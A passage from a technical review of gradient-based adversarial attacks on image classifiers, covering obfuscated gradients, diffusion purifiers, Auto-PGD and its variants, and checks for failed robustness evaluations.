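To see that it ignores rescaling and shifts, replace every logit zᵢ with azᵢ + b, where a is positive. The order of the logits stays the same, so the formula picks out the same classes. The difference between any two logits becomes

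(azᵢ + b) − (azⱼ + b) = a(zᵢ − zⱼ).

The shift b has dropped out, and the factor a cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. For logits of 3, 1 and 0, the loss is −2/3. Multiplying the logits by 100 and adding 7 gives 307, 107 and 7, and the loss is −200/300, which is still −2/3.

Croce and Hein say that their difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss has the same degrees of freedom as the classifier's decision. This is a slight overstatement, because applying any increasing function to all the logits preserves the decision but can change the loss. For example, cubing logits of 3, 1 and 0 gives 27, 1 and 0, which changes the loss from −0.67 to −0.96. A defence could still use such a transformation to flatten the gradient.

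For an attack on a chosen class t, the numerator becomes z_y − z_t. If t has the third-largest logit, keeping the old denominator would make the loss −1 everywhere nearby, so its gradient would be zero. The targeted version therefore divides by z_π₁ − (z_π₃ + z_π₄)/2. It requires at least four classes, one more than the untargeted version.

Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. With the PGD version that most often did best, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under cross-entropy, 50.42% under the margin loss and 50.47% under DLR. On individual models, accuracy under the margin loss was up to 21 points higher than under DLR and at most 5 points lower. For models trained against ℓ2 perturbations, the choice of loss made little difference.

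A gradient can also push the attack in a poor direction when one term of the loss has a much larger gradient than the others and dominates. Talluri (2026) describes these as imbalanced gradients in *AUTO-ART*, a survey with an accompanying toolkit for robustness tests. Neither the margin loss nor DLR prevents this, since both add up the gradients of several logits.

### Obfuscated gradients and how to get round them

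Changing the loss doesn't help if the defence itself spoils the gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that follows from a defence's design, and distinguish three forms:

- shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, because the defence contains an operation with no useful slope or is numerically unstable;
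- stochastic gradients change from one run to the next, because the defence makes random choices when it classifies an image;
- vanishing or exploding gradients arise when the defence applies a network many times in a row, which multiplies many slopes together.

Thermometer encoding shatters the gradient by replacing each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.69 leaves the code unchanged, while raising it to 0.71 turns another zero into a one. The gradient is therefore zero except at the jumps, where it is undefined.

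Athalye and colleagues proposed backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) as a remedy. The attack uses the real defence to compute the prediction but substitutes a similar smooth function when it computes the gradient. For thermometer encoding, a ramp replaces each jump. Many other defences clean the image and return something close to the original, so the identity function is a good enough substitute. The attacker then computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image and applies it to the original. Using the substitute in the forward pass too worked much less well or not at all, because the attack was then optimising against a different model.

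A CIFAR-10 network that combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training had 80% accuracy under its developers' attack but 30% under BPDA. Adversarial training without the encoding did better than 30%. Athalye and colleagues attributed this to the combined network having been trained against its developers' weaker attack.

Attacks can handle random defences with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several random draws before each step. Suppose a coordinate's true gradient is 1 and the defence adds noise with a standard deviation of 3. A single draw has the correct sign about 63% of the time, and the average of 20 draws about 93%.

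One defence randomly resized and padded ImageNet images, and its developers had said that an attack covering every possible resizing and padding was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used expectation over transformation (EOT) to lower the model's accuracy from 32.8% to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image on all ten random draws.

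If a defence runs a long optimisation loop g, the attacker can set x = h(z) and search over z, where h is a differentiable function whose outputs the loop leaves unchanged. Since g(h(z)) = h(z), the gradient doesn't have to pass through the loop. BPDA often suffices here too. PixelDefend uses a generative model to move an image towards more probable ones, and its accuracy under attack fell from 46% to 9% when the attack treated it as the identity.

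Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, excluding those with proofs of robustness, and attacked each under its developers' own threat model. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

| Defence | Remedy | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | BPDA | 0% |
| Input transformations (JPEG, cropping and others) | BPDA, EOT | 0% |
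| Randomly dropping units | EOT | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | EOT | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | confident adversarial examples | 5% |
| PixelDefend | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | BPDA | 55% |
| Cascade adversarial training | none needed | 15% |
| Adversarial training | none needed | 47% |

Each figure is for the defence alone, although the developers of several had also combined theirs with adversarial training. Defense-GAN's 55% is poor evidence of robustness, because its generator can produce adversarial examples. A perfect version of the defence would leave these images unchanged, and attacking with them failed only because of errors in the real version's search.

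### Gradient masking in TRADES

Adversarial training performed well in this test, but some forms of it can mask gradients by accident. TRADES minimises ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty, weighted by β, for changes in the output probabilities when an attack perturbs the image. This loss has no random or non-differentiable terms.

*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that some training runs produce models that only look robust. One unstable run had 28.7% accuracy under ten-step PGD but 10.4% under AutoAttack. Square, which queries the model without using gradients, reduced accuracy to 12.2%, so it was far more effective than PGD despite having less information about the model. Smaller batches, a lower β and a higher learning rate made such runs more likely, and the same settings could produce masked gradients in one run but not in another. Choosing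 the run with the best PGD accuracy may therefore select a model with masked gradients.

The paper detects these runs with the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, introduced to measure how close PGD is to finishing. If g is the gradient at the current perturbation δ, then for an ℓ∞ budget

FOSC = ε‖g‖₁ − δ·g.

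FOSC is how much further the loss could rise inside the cube if it were linear with slope g. With ε = 1 and g = (2, −1), this linear loss is highest at the corner (1, −1), where FOSC is 3 − 3 = 0. At (1, 0.5), FOSC is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, which is the gain from moving the second coordinate down to −1.

A high FOSC value means that PGD could still increase the loss, so its result is unreliable. A low value is harder to interpret, because FOSC is also zero when the gradient vanishes. For the model with logits multiplied by 100, FOSC would be zero at every point. In the unstable TRADES runs, a high FOSC value is the warning sign, and the proposed fix is to add Gaussian noise to the training images whenever FOSC exceeds a threshold.

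### Faulty gradients through diffusion purifiers

Wrong gradients have distorted recent results most for defences that use diffusion-based purifiers. A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. DiffPure, the best-known purifier, adds noise to the image to obscure the perturbation, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, and classifies the result. The process is random and can take dozens of steps, so it has two of the problems that Athalye and colleagues described.

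Standard backpropagation stores the internal values of every denoising step, which takes too much memory. DiffPure's developers used the adjoint method, which approximates the gradient by solving a second equation backwards, and measured 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) lowered this to 46.84% with a better approximation of the gradient.

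Gradient checkpointing avoids the approximation. The program saves only the image after each denoising step. During the backward pass, it recomputes one step at a time, takes that step's gradient and discards the internal values. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, used this method to lower DiffPure's accuracy to 42.75%.

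Programs meant to compute exact gradients can still get them wrong. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found errors in all the earlier checkpointing code they examined. In some programs, rounding made the backward pass call the diffusion model at slightly different times from the forward pass. Others averaged over too few random draws. With these errors fixed, accuracy fell to 48.05%, from the 62.11% that *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) had measured with checkpointing.

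The most extreme case is MimicDiffusion, which generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attack must differentiate it a second time, which standard software doesn't do by default. The attack in the original evaluation therefore had no meaningful gradient to follow, and the reported accuracy was 92.67%. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing gradient path and measured 2.73%. *TARO* (2026) warns of the same problem in purifiers that run their own optimisation.

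These last two figures also differ in how they count a success, which matters for any random defence. Suppose an altered image fools the classifier on 10% of purifications. Testing it once gives 90% accuracy. Testing it ten times and counting any error as a failure gives 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%, and taking the majority answer of the ten gives almost 100%. Kassis and colleagues report DiffPure under several rules, in each case on 256 images:

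| Gradient | Any of ten purifications wrong | Majority of ten |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA with the identity | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| Exact | 17.19% | 39.45% |

The first column suits an attacker who can resubmit an image until it works, as a spammer can. The rule is harsh because the attack tests ten purifications at every step and stops at the first error. Du and colleagues warn that stopping at the first random failure can overstate an attack's strength, so they save the perturbed images and retest them on many fresh purifications. Increasing the number of purifications from one to 50 lowered accuracy from 45.69% to 42.75% under their own attack, but raised it from 55.49% to 61.57% under the earlier DiffAttack, evidently because many of DiffAttack's successes had been luck.

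Better gradients therefore explain the fall from about 71% to the mid-to-high forties, but the 17.19% figure is due in large part to the scoring rule. Kassis and colleagues also compare 17.19% with the 36.91% from an earlier study under the same rule. The earlier study used PGD, while they used AutoAttack, so the gradients may not explain the whole difference.

Researchers disagree about whether to average the gradient. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that averaging over all purifications mixes useful gradients with misleading ones, and their attack concentrates on the vulnerable purifications. When Kassis and colleagues reran the attack with corrected gradients, it had no clear advantage on DiffPure. On another purifier it was weaker than the ordinary attack, leaving majority-vote accuracy at 25.39% compared with 16.8%. These results are good evidence that DiffHammer's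 earlier gains came from compensating for bad gradients.

BPDA is a poor substitute for exact gradients here because a diffusion purifier is not close to the identity function. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that blurring and JPEG compression largely preserve unaltered images, whereas diffusion models change them substantially. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) tests its purifier with exact gradients, 200 PGD steps and 20 random draws, but *PurSAMERE* (2026) still bases its main comparisons with other purifiers on BPDA. The same mistake has spread to privacy research, where *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds that some defences against reconstructing a model's training data only make the gradients harder for a fixed attack to use.

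### Signs that an attack has failed

An evaluator can catch many of these failures with a few extra runs. The simplest is to raise the perturbation budget until the attack should succeed. With pixels between 0 and 1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn every test image into the same uniform grey. The model assigns that grey image to one class, so on ten equally common classes its true robust accuracy is at most 10%. At a budget of 1, the attacker can replace any image with any other, so robust accuracy must be zero unless the model always gives the same answer. If measured robust accuracy levels off above these limits, the attack is missing adversarial examples that exist.

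Another sign of masked gradients is a black-box attack that beats a white-box one, as in the unstable TRADES run. The published results for thermometer encoding also showed this before anyone broke the defence. Adversarial examples made on a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, while the developers' white-box attack left it at 80%.

Athalye and colleagues add two more checks. A single-step attack shouldn't beat an iterative one, and random sampling of 100,000 or more points shouldn't find adversarial examples that PGD misses. Failing either check shows that the attack is failing but doesn't identify the cause. In Rajhans and Khawarev's experiments, FGSM beat PGD because PGD's steps were too short, not because of masked gradients. If random sampling finds nothing, PGD may still have missed adversarial examples, because they can be too rare for sampling to find.

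If the loss is still rising at the last step, the attack has not finished and needs more steps or larger ones. A flat loss is weaker evidence that the attack has finished. Croce and Hein ran 1,000 steps of PGD with momentum at seven step sizes and found that the loss tended to level off below the value a better attack reached. On a model whose gradient has vanished, the loss is flat from the first step.

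Athalye and colleagues found at least one of their signs in every gradient-masking defence they knew of, but they don't claim the list is complete. Talluri's toolkit automates some of the checks, including FOSC, and Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations it flagged did mask their gradients. That figure doesn't measure how many masked models the toolkit missed. Carlini and colleagues consider standard attacks with default settings insufficient for evaluating any new defence. They ask evaluators to work out why existing attacks might fail on it and to design an attack that wouldn't.

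### What the path of an attack reveals

Since the final score can hide a failed attack, some researchers record what happens at every step. *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, from August 2026, did this for 3,000 correctly classified images per model. It is a small study, with one dataset (Fashion-MNIST, the small grey images of clothing) and one network of about 50,000 parameters. It compares an ordinary model with two adversarially trained ones, whose training budgets were 0.1 and 0.2:

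| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Under PGD, ε = 0.1 | Under PGD, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The average loss curves of the two trained models were similar, and their final values differed by only 0.052. The paper contrasts this with the gap of nearly 60 points in robust accuracy and concludes that loss curves don't reliably show how robust a model is. However, that gap is at ε = 0.2, while the curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the models' robust accuracies differ by only 2.3 points. One would expect similar curves from models that are about equally robust at that budget.

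The alignment of successive gradients differed between the models, although the abstract also describes it as similar. At the first step, the average cosine between successive gradients was 0.758 for the model trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. The model with less consistent gradients was more robust at the larger budget, so the difference in alignment would not let an evaluator rank the models.

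The number of steps before each image failed separated the models most clearly. Most images failed after one step on the ordinary model, failures were spread over the run on the model trained at 0.1, and many images survived all 20 steps on the model trained at 0.2. This measure has a built-in advantage, because the share of images that never fail is the robust accuracy under that attack. It can separate the two trained models only slightly at ε = 0.1, where about 85% and 89% of the images they classify correctly survive even three restarts.

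Wang and colleagues provide better evidence that networks with similar losses can differ in robustness. They trained an eight-layer CIFAR-10 network several times with 20-step PGD, changing only the step size, and then attacked each version. Robustness varied with the step size, but the losses on the final round of training examples had almost the same distribution in every version. FOSC values did differ, and were closer to zero for the more robust networks.

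## Changes to the step rule

Even with a sound gradient and a suitable loss, PGD can miss an adversarial example because of its step rule. It takes steps of a fixed size, keeps only the signs of the gradient's components, clips the perturbation to the cube after every step, and does not use earlier gradients. Researchers have tried changing each of these.

### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein introduced Auto-PGD so that an evaluator would need to choose only the number of steps. It takes large steps at first, to explore the cube, and smaller ones later, to improve on the best perturbation found so far. At step k it computes where ordinary PGD would go,

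z = P( δₖ + ηₖ · sign(gₖ) ),

and then combines that move with the previous one:

δₖ₊₁ = P( δₖ + 0.75(z − δₖ) + 0.25(δₖ − δₖ₋₁) ).

Here ηₖ is the current step size, and P is again the projection. The last term is momentum, which adds part of the previous move to the next one.

Momentum can break a cycle. In the harder version of the three-pixel example, PGD alternates between (8, −4, −2) and (8, −4, 0) and never tries the adversarial perturbation between them. Suppose we switch on momentum just after the attack has moved from (8, −4, −2) to (8, −4, 0). The gradient would send the third coordinate back by 2, and the previous move was +2, so its new value is

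0 + 0.75 × (−2) + 0.25 × 2 = −1.

This is the best value for that coordinate, and the attack succeeds.

The step size starts at 2ε, which is enough to cross the whole cube. Auto-PGD reviews it at checkpoints that become more frequent as the run goes on. In a run of 100 steps they come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

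- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since then.

The 75% rule detects steps that keep overshooting. It would miss a cycle of five perturbations in which the loss rises four times and then drops back, because 80% of the steps raise the loss. The other condition catches that case, since the best loss never improves. After halving the step, Auto-PGD restarts from the perturbation with the highest loss so far. The checkpoint at step 99 comes too late to affect a 100-step run, so the smallest possible step size is ε/64.

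The checkpoints are set as fractions of the total number of steps, so a longer run explores for more steps. When Croce and Hein varied the length from 25 to 1,000 steps, the loss rose more slowly in the longer runs but ended higher. Fixed-step PGD gained little from extra steps.

They also compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum). They ran each attack five times on each of 43 models, with 100 steps per run. The fixed-step column below shows results for steps of ε/4 with momentum, the version that most often did best.

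| Loss | Fixed step, average robust accuracy | Auto-PGD, average robust accuracy | Models where Auto-PGD beat all six versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 of 43 |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 of 43 |
| Difference-of-logits ratio | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 of 43 |

The new step rule lowered average accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Switching fixed-step PGD from cross-entropy to the margin loss lowered it by 4.4 points, so the loss mattered more than the step rule on these models.

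Auto-PGD did worse than fixed-step PGD mainly on models with misleading gradients, where a fixed step of 2ε was best. On one CIFAR-10 model under cross-entropy, steps of 2ε reduced accuracy to 51.29%, compared with 54.80% for Auto-PGD and 58.24% for steps of ε/4. Auto-PGD also starts with steps of 2ε but soon shrinks them if the loss does not rise steadily, which ends the random search that works on such models.

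Auto-PGD is now widely used as part of AutoAttack, while fixed-step PGD often serves as an additional check. For example, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses the version of AutoAttack for randomised models and adds PGD with five restarts and 10 to 100 steps as a diagnostic.

### Raw gradients and the hidden perturbation

*Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that using the gradient itself instead of its signs, so that the step is α · g, weakened the attack when this change was made alone. It did so even though this step lets the coordinates that matter most move farthest.

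They blame much of this on clipping. Suppose the budget is 8 and a coordinate starts at zero. Its first raw step is +20, and the next two are −3 each:

| Step | Clipped after every step | Hidden value | Hidden value after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | 8 | 20 | 8 |
| −3 | 5 | 17 | 8 |
| −3 | 2 | 14 | 8 |

Clipping after every step reduces the large first step to 8, and two weak steps in the other direction then undo most of it. The remedy is to keep a hidden perturbation h that may leave the cube, and to clip only the copy that goes into the model:

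h ← h + α · ∇L(x + P(h)).

If h starts at zero, it equals α times the sum of the gradients so far. A coordinate therefore crosses from one side of the cube to the other only when its component of that sum changes sign. The method takes no more forward or backward passes than PGD and only has to store h in addition.

Yang and colleagues tested all three updates on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model at 8/255, with tuned step sizes. PGD started from a random perturbation and the other two from zero.

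| Update | Accuracy after 1 step | After 3 steps | After 7 steps | Coordinates at the boundary after 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign (ordinary PGD) | 65.51% | 46.74% | 43.19% | 86.9% |
| Raw gradient, clipped every step | 58.74% | 46.70% | 44.54% | 59.1% |
| Raw gradient, hidden perturbation | 55.65% | 45.14% | 42.88% | 70.6% |

The last column directly measures how close PGD comes to the corners. It also shows that the attack nearest to a corner is not always the strongest, since the hidden-perturbation attack beat PGD even though far fewer of its coordinates were at the boundary.

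This weakens their explanation of why sign steps work. They prove an upper bound on the gain from a step for a network with one hidden layer and a squared-error loss. The bound grows with the size of the change in δ and with the loss before and after the step. They infer that PGD does well because sign steps change more pixels and bring more of them to the boundary. But the bound only limits the gain from above, so a large step in a useless direction can satisfy it and still gain nothing.

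Across 19 combinations of model and budget, the hidden perturbation lowered accuracy after seven steps by only 0 to 1.15 percentage points more than PGD did, and the gap shrank with more steps. Replacing the first two steps of a 100-step Auto-PGD run with the new update lowered accuracy by at most a further 0.33 points. The gains were larger when the attacker made perturbations on one undefended model and used them against another. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the share of perturbations that also fooled a second undefended network rose from 65.74% to 79.66%.

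The method also improved adversarial training, but the PGD baseline was weak. A residual network trained on five-step PGD examples had a robust accuracy of 29.32%, and one trained on the new attack's examples had 44.67%. With ten steps, the accuracies were 38.15% and 47.16%. Mądry and colleagues had reached 45.8% years earlier with seven-step PGD on a wider network, so part of the improvement may be due to the weak baseline.

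Dropping the sign also makes the length of each step depend on the size of the gradient again, so a model whose gradients are a thousand times smaller needs a step size a thousand times larger. Because input gradients are usually small and differ in scale between models, Yang and colleagues had to search step sizes from 1 to more than 10,000.

### Frank-Wolfe steps

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts used the Frank-Wolfe attack to study gradient signs. Each step moves the perturbation a fraction γ of the way to the corner of the cube given by the signs of the gradient, so the perturbation stays in the cube without projection.

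The length of the move depends on where a coordinate already is. With γ = 0.2, a coordinate at 0.9ε moves outwards by only 0.02ε if its gradient is positive, but back by 0.38ε if its gradient is negative. A late change of sign can therefore undo many earlier steps. If the sign never changes, a coordinate that starts at zero reaches

ε(1 − (1 − γ)ᵀ)

after T steps, which is 0.89ε after ten steps and 0.99ε after twenty. It approaches the edge without quite reaching it, whereas a PGD step of 0.2ε would take it there in five.

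Avoiding projection saves almost no computation in ℓ∞, where projection is only clipping. The attack's main benefit is that its distortion ratio is linked to changes in the gradient's signs, which makes it more useful for examining a model's gradients than for lowering the model's accuracy as far as possible.

### A penalty for leaving the cube

Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Gradient Descent*, argue that clipping can work against an attack. The loss function takes no account of the cube, so its gradient may keep pushing a perturbation outwards while the useful ones lie in another direction. Their attack, also called Constrained Gradient Descent (CGD), lets the perturbation leave the cube and adds the excess to the loss:

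w · L_class + (1 − w) · Σ (overrun of each coordinate)².

Each coordinate's penalty is the square of its overrun, the distance by which it exceeds its limit, and the attack minimises the total. If the limit is 8, a coordinate at 11 has an overrun of 3 and a penalty of 9, while one at 8.5 has a penalty of 0.25. The slope of the penalty is proportional to the overrun, so coordinates far outside their limits get the strongest push back.

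CGD starts from a random perturbation and goes through four stages:

1. It moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that helps the attack.
2. It continues mainly by reducing the classification loss, and may pass a threshold set outside the cube.
3. Once outside the threshold, it repeatedly halves w, so that the penalty counts for more and pulls the perturbation back.
4. It shrinks the threshold towards the cube every 15 steps.

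At every step, the program clips a copy of the perturbed image, rounds its pixels to whole colour levels and checks whether the model misclassifies it. CGD also uses the size of the gradient, through Adam, an optimiser more often used to train networks. Unlike the hidden-perturbation attack, CGD computes gradients outside the cube, where the model receives the unclipped image.

Lin and colleagues mainly studied targeted attacks, and they changed the loss as well. The targeted margin loss lowers only the highest competing logit. On some images, two wrong classes took turns at the top and the target never caught up. Their minimal-difference loss lowers every logit above the target's at once:

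Σᵢ max(0, zᵢ − z_t).

If the target class has a logit of 2 and the other classes have 4, 3 and 1, the loss is (4 − 2) + (3 − 2) = 3, and reducing it lowers both of the higher logits. Auto-PGD found 0.5% to 12.3% more adversarial examples on average with this loss than with the usual ones. When both attacks used it, CGD found 0.3% to 1.3% more than Auto-PGD and took 11% to 19% less time. The loss therefore accounts for most of the improvement. CGD's advantage over Auto-PGD was statistically significant in 11 of 16 combinations of dataset, defence and budget.

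The comparison also slightly favours CGD, because Lin and colleagues tuned its starting threshold for each defence, using values from 1.5ε to 8ε, while Auto-PGD needs no such tuning.

In 10,000 targeted attempts on one CIFAR-10 model with a perturbation limit of 16/255, CGD found 199 adversarial examples that Auto-PGD missed, and missed 165 that Auto-PGD found. Replacing Auto-PGD with CGD would therefore add a net 34 examples, while running both would add 199.

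### Conjugate-gradient attacks

When the loss has a long, narrow ridge, an attack that follows the steepest slope tends to zigzag from one side to the other. The conjugate gradient method reduces this by combining each new gradient with the previous search direction. Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, turned it into an attack called Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG):

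sₖ = gₖ + βₖ sₖ₋₁,

βₖ = gₖ · (gₖ − gₖ₋₁) / ( sₖ₋₁ · (gₖ₋₁ − gₖ) ),

δₖ₊₁ = P( δₖ + ηₖ · sign(sₖ) ).

Suppose the previous gradient and search direction were both (1, 2), and the new gradient is (2, −1). The numerator is (2, −1) · (1, −3) = 5 and the denominator is (1, 2) · (−1, 3) = 5, so β = 1 and the new direction is (3, 1). ACG therefore keeps increasing the second coordinate, while ordinary PGD would start decreasing it because the gradient in that coordinate is now negative.

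On a quadratic function of n variables, the original conjugate gradient method reaches the optimum in at most n steps if it chooses each step length exactly. ACG has no such guarantee because its loss is not quadratic, and because it keeps only the signs of the direction's components, projects onto the cube, and takes its step sizes from Auto-PGD's schedule.

With the margin loss, 100 steps and five runs for each attack, ACG lowered accuracy more than Auto-PGD did on 63 of 64 models, by 0.14 to 1.18 percentage points on 62 of them and by 6.10 points on the other. On about three-quarters of the models, one ACG run did at least as well as five Auto-PGD runs. The two attacks take almost the same time per step.

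ACG succeeds partly because it switches between wrong classes during the attack. On CIFAR-10, the highest-scoring wrong class changed at least once for 42.47% of images under ACG but only 1.36% under Auto-PGD. Among the images that only ACG caused the model to misclassify, 96.14% had a different highest-scoring wrong class at the end. ACG also moved farther at each step, whereas under Auto-PGD, projection often returned the perturbation close to its previous position.

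On the model with the 6.10-point gain, Yamamura and colleagues also ran the attack with conjugate directions only while the step size was 2ε and ordinary gradients afterwards. It still succeeded on 55.77% of images, the same as ACG. When they reversed the order, it succeeded on 50.85%, compared with 49.67% for Auto-PGD. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from using conjugate directions during the early, large steps.

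Croce and Hein also report results for the same model, so ACG can be compared with an attack that deliberately tries several wrong classes. Every run below has 100 steps. The last row uses a targeted difference-of-logits-ratio loss, and the other rows use the margin loss.

| Attack | Runs | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, steps of ε/4 | 5 | 51.44% |
| Auto-PGD | 5 | 50.25% |
| ACG | 1 | 46.60% |
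| ACG | 5 | 44.23% |
| Auto-PGD, one run for each of nine wrong classes | 9 | 41.74% |

Targeting each class with Auto-PGD was more effective than ACG, but it took almost twice as many steps as five ACG runs. A single ACG run achieved about half of the improvement that targeted Auto-PGD made over untargeted Auto-PGD.

*Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* proposes ReACG, an attack meant to search more widely still. The paper reports that β is usually below 10 but sometimes reaches about 500, which makes the new direction almost the same as the previous one. When β is large relative to the typical ratio between the new gradient and the previous direction, ReACG recalculates it from gradients scaled to unit length and uses the result if it is smaller.

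ReACG also delays the first checkpoint from step 22 to step 43 of 100, which nearly doubles the time at the largest step size. An automated search on five CIFAR-10 models produced this schedule. On ten ImageNet models with the margin loss, ReACG lowered accuracy by 0.46 to 0.96 points more than Auto-PGD, and by 0.10 to 0.34 points more than ACG. But Auto-PGD was the strongest of the three on a CIFAR-10 defence that combines two networks, leaving 69.42% accuracy compared with 70.10% for ReACG.

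### How PGD gets caught in a cycle

An evaluator can safely stop a fixed-step PGD run at the first repeated perturbation, as Doldo and colleagues did. Most of these changes remove that advantage.

The simplest cycle has two points. In the drawing below, the perturbation has two coordinates, the budget is 1 and the step is 0.5. The loss is highest at the cross, which is outside the allowed set, and falls with distance from the cross. The numbers mark the perturbation after each step.

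```
 δ₂
0.5 |         1         3
0.3 |                   ↕           ×
0.0 0                   2
    +---------+---------+-----------+
    0        0.5        1          1.6   δ₁
```

At point 2, the gradient points up and to the right. A step leads to (1.5, 0.5), and projection returns it to (1, 0.5), which is point 3. There the gradient points down and to the right, so the next step leads back to point 2. The attack alternates between these two points until it runs out of steps.

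Stopping at the first repeat gives the same result as finishing the run, but that result may be wrong. Suppose the model misclassifies every perturbation within 0.62 of the cross. The allowed perturbation (1, 0.3) is 0.60 away and is adversarial, while points 2 and 3 are about 0.67 and 0.63 away and are not. PGD would report the image as robust however long it ran. If the adversarial region had a radius of 0.5, it would lie entirely outside the cube, and PGD would follow the same cycle and correctly report the image as robust.

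On one CIFAR-10 model, Doldo and colleagues recorded a two-point cycle that began after 845 steps and a four-point cycle that began after 934. Cycles of four or more points were much more common on CIFAR images than on ImageNet. To detect repeats without storing every perturbation, the program multiplies each one by a fixed random vector and stores only the resulting number. In principle, two different perturbations could give the same number, but on all 12 models the measured accuracy was the same with and without early stopping.

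The table shows how many steps this saved with a limit of 1,000 steps per image.

| Dataset | Models tested | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5 | 90–92% on four models, 42% on one |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 95–96% on two models, 46% on one |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 96% on two models, under 2% on two |

Running time fell by almost as much. On the two CIFAR-100 models with few cycles, the checks slowed the attack by up to 2%. With a limit of 100 steps there is less to save, but the reduction was still between 20% and 60% on several models.

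The shortcut doesn't work for Auto-PGD. Momentum makes the next move depend on the previous perturbation as well as the current one, and the step size may change at the next checkpoint, so a run that returns to an earlier perturbation won't necessarily repeat itself from there. The shortcut also doesn't work on a defence that makes random choices, because the gradient at the same perturbation may differ the next time.

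### The dispute over Auto-PGD

Doldo and colleagues also claim that fixed-step PGD is often a stronger attack than Auto-PGD. They compared the two on seven models, using cross-entropy loss and at most 500 steps per image. Auto-PGD divided its steps among five runs, while PGD made a single run with a step size of ε/4. The table lists the models by their RobustBench names, and a positive difference means PGD was stronger.

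| Model | Auto-PGD | Fixed-step PGD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, Improving_edm | 56.48% | 45.02% | +11.46 |
| CIFAR-100, XCiT-L12 | 38.46% | 38.93% | −0.47 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 48.41% | 48.19% | +0.22 |
| CIFAR-100, Improving_trades | 51.01% | 40.30% | +10.71 |
| CIFAR-10, Carmon2019 | 69.35% | 62.02% | +7.33 |
| CIFAR-10, XCiT-L12 | 70.09% | 59.05% | +11.04 |
| CIFAR-10, R18_ddpm | 58.38% | 59.61% | −1.23 |

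The claim depends on the four models with large differences. One of them, Carmon2019, was also in the original evaluation of Auto-PGD, where Croce and Hein attacked it with the same loss, budget and total number of steps. They measured 61.86% under PGD with steps of ε/4 and 61.47% under Auto-PGD. The two papers' PGD results agree to within 0.2 points, but their Auto-PGD results differ by almost eight. Even a single 100-step run of Auto-PGD gave Croce and Hein 61.74%. Yamamura and colleagues later ran Auto-PGD on the same model with the margin loss and measured about 60.4%, close to the 60.48% that Croce and Hein had reported for that loss.

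The results for the two CIFAR-100 models with the largest gaps also look doubtful. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* tests Auto-PGD on what appear to be the same models, judging by their accuracy on unaltered images, and reports 40.70% and 37.47% with the margin loss, against the 56.48% and 51.01% in the table. Cross-entropy may be a poor loss for these models, but that would not explain why Auto-PGD did so much worse than PGD with the same loss. Doldo and colleagues also say that switching to the difference-of-logits-ratio loss changed their Auto-PGD results only marginally, whereas the other paper measured 40.78% with that loss on the first model, almost 16 points below the 56.48% they reported with cross-entropy.

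A separate objection to the original comparison is that PGD may have spent much of each run in a cycle when it could have restarted. This is reasonable for models on which PGD cycles early. On the R18_ddpm model, PGD stopped after a median of 33 steps on the images it failed to break. On Carmon2019 the median was 442, so most of the 100-step runs in the original comparison would have ended before a cycle began. Restarting after each cycle also helped little. It lowered accuracy by at most 0.34 points on the seven models, and on two of them it made the attack very slightly worse.

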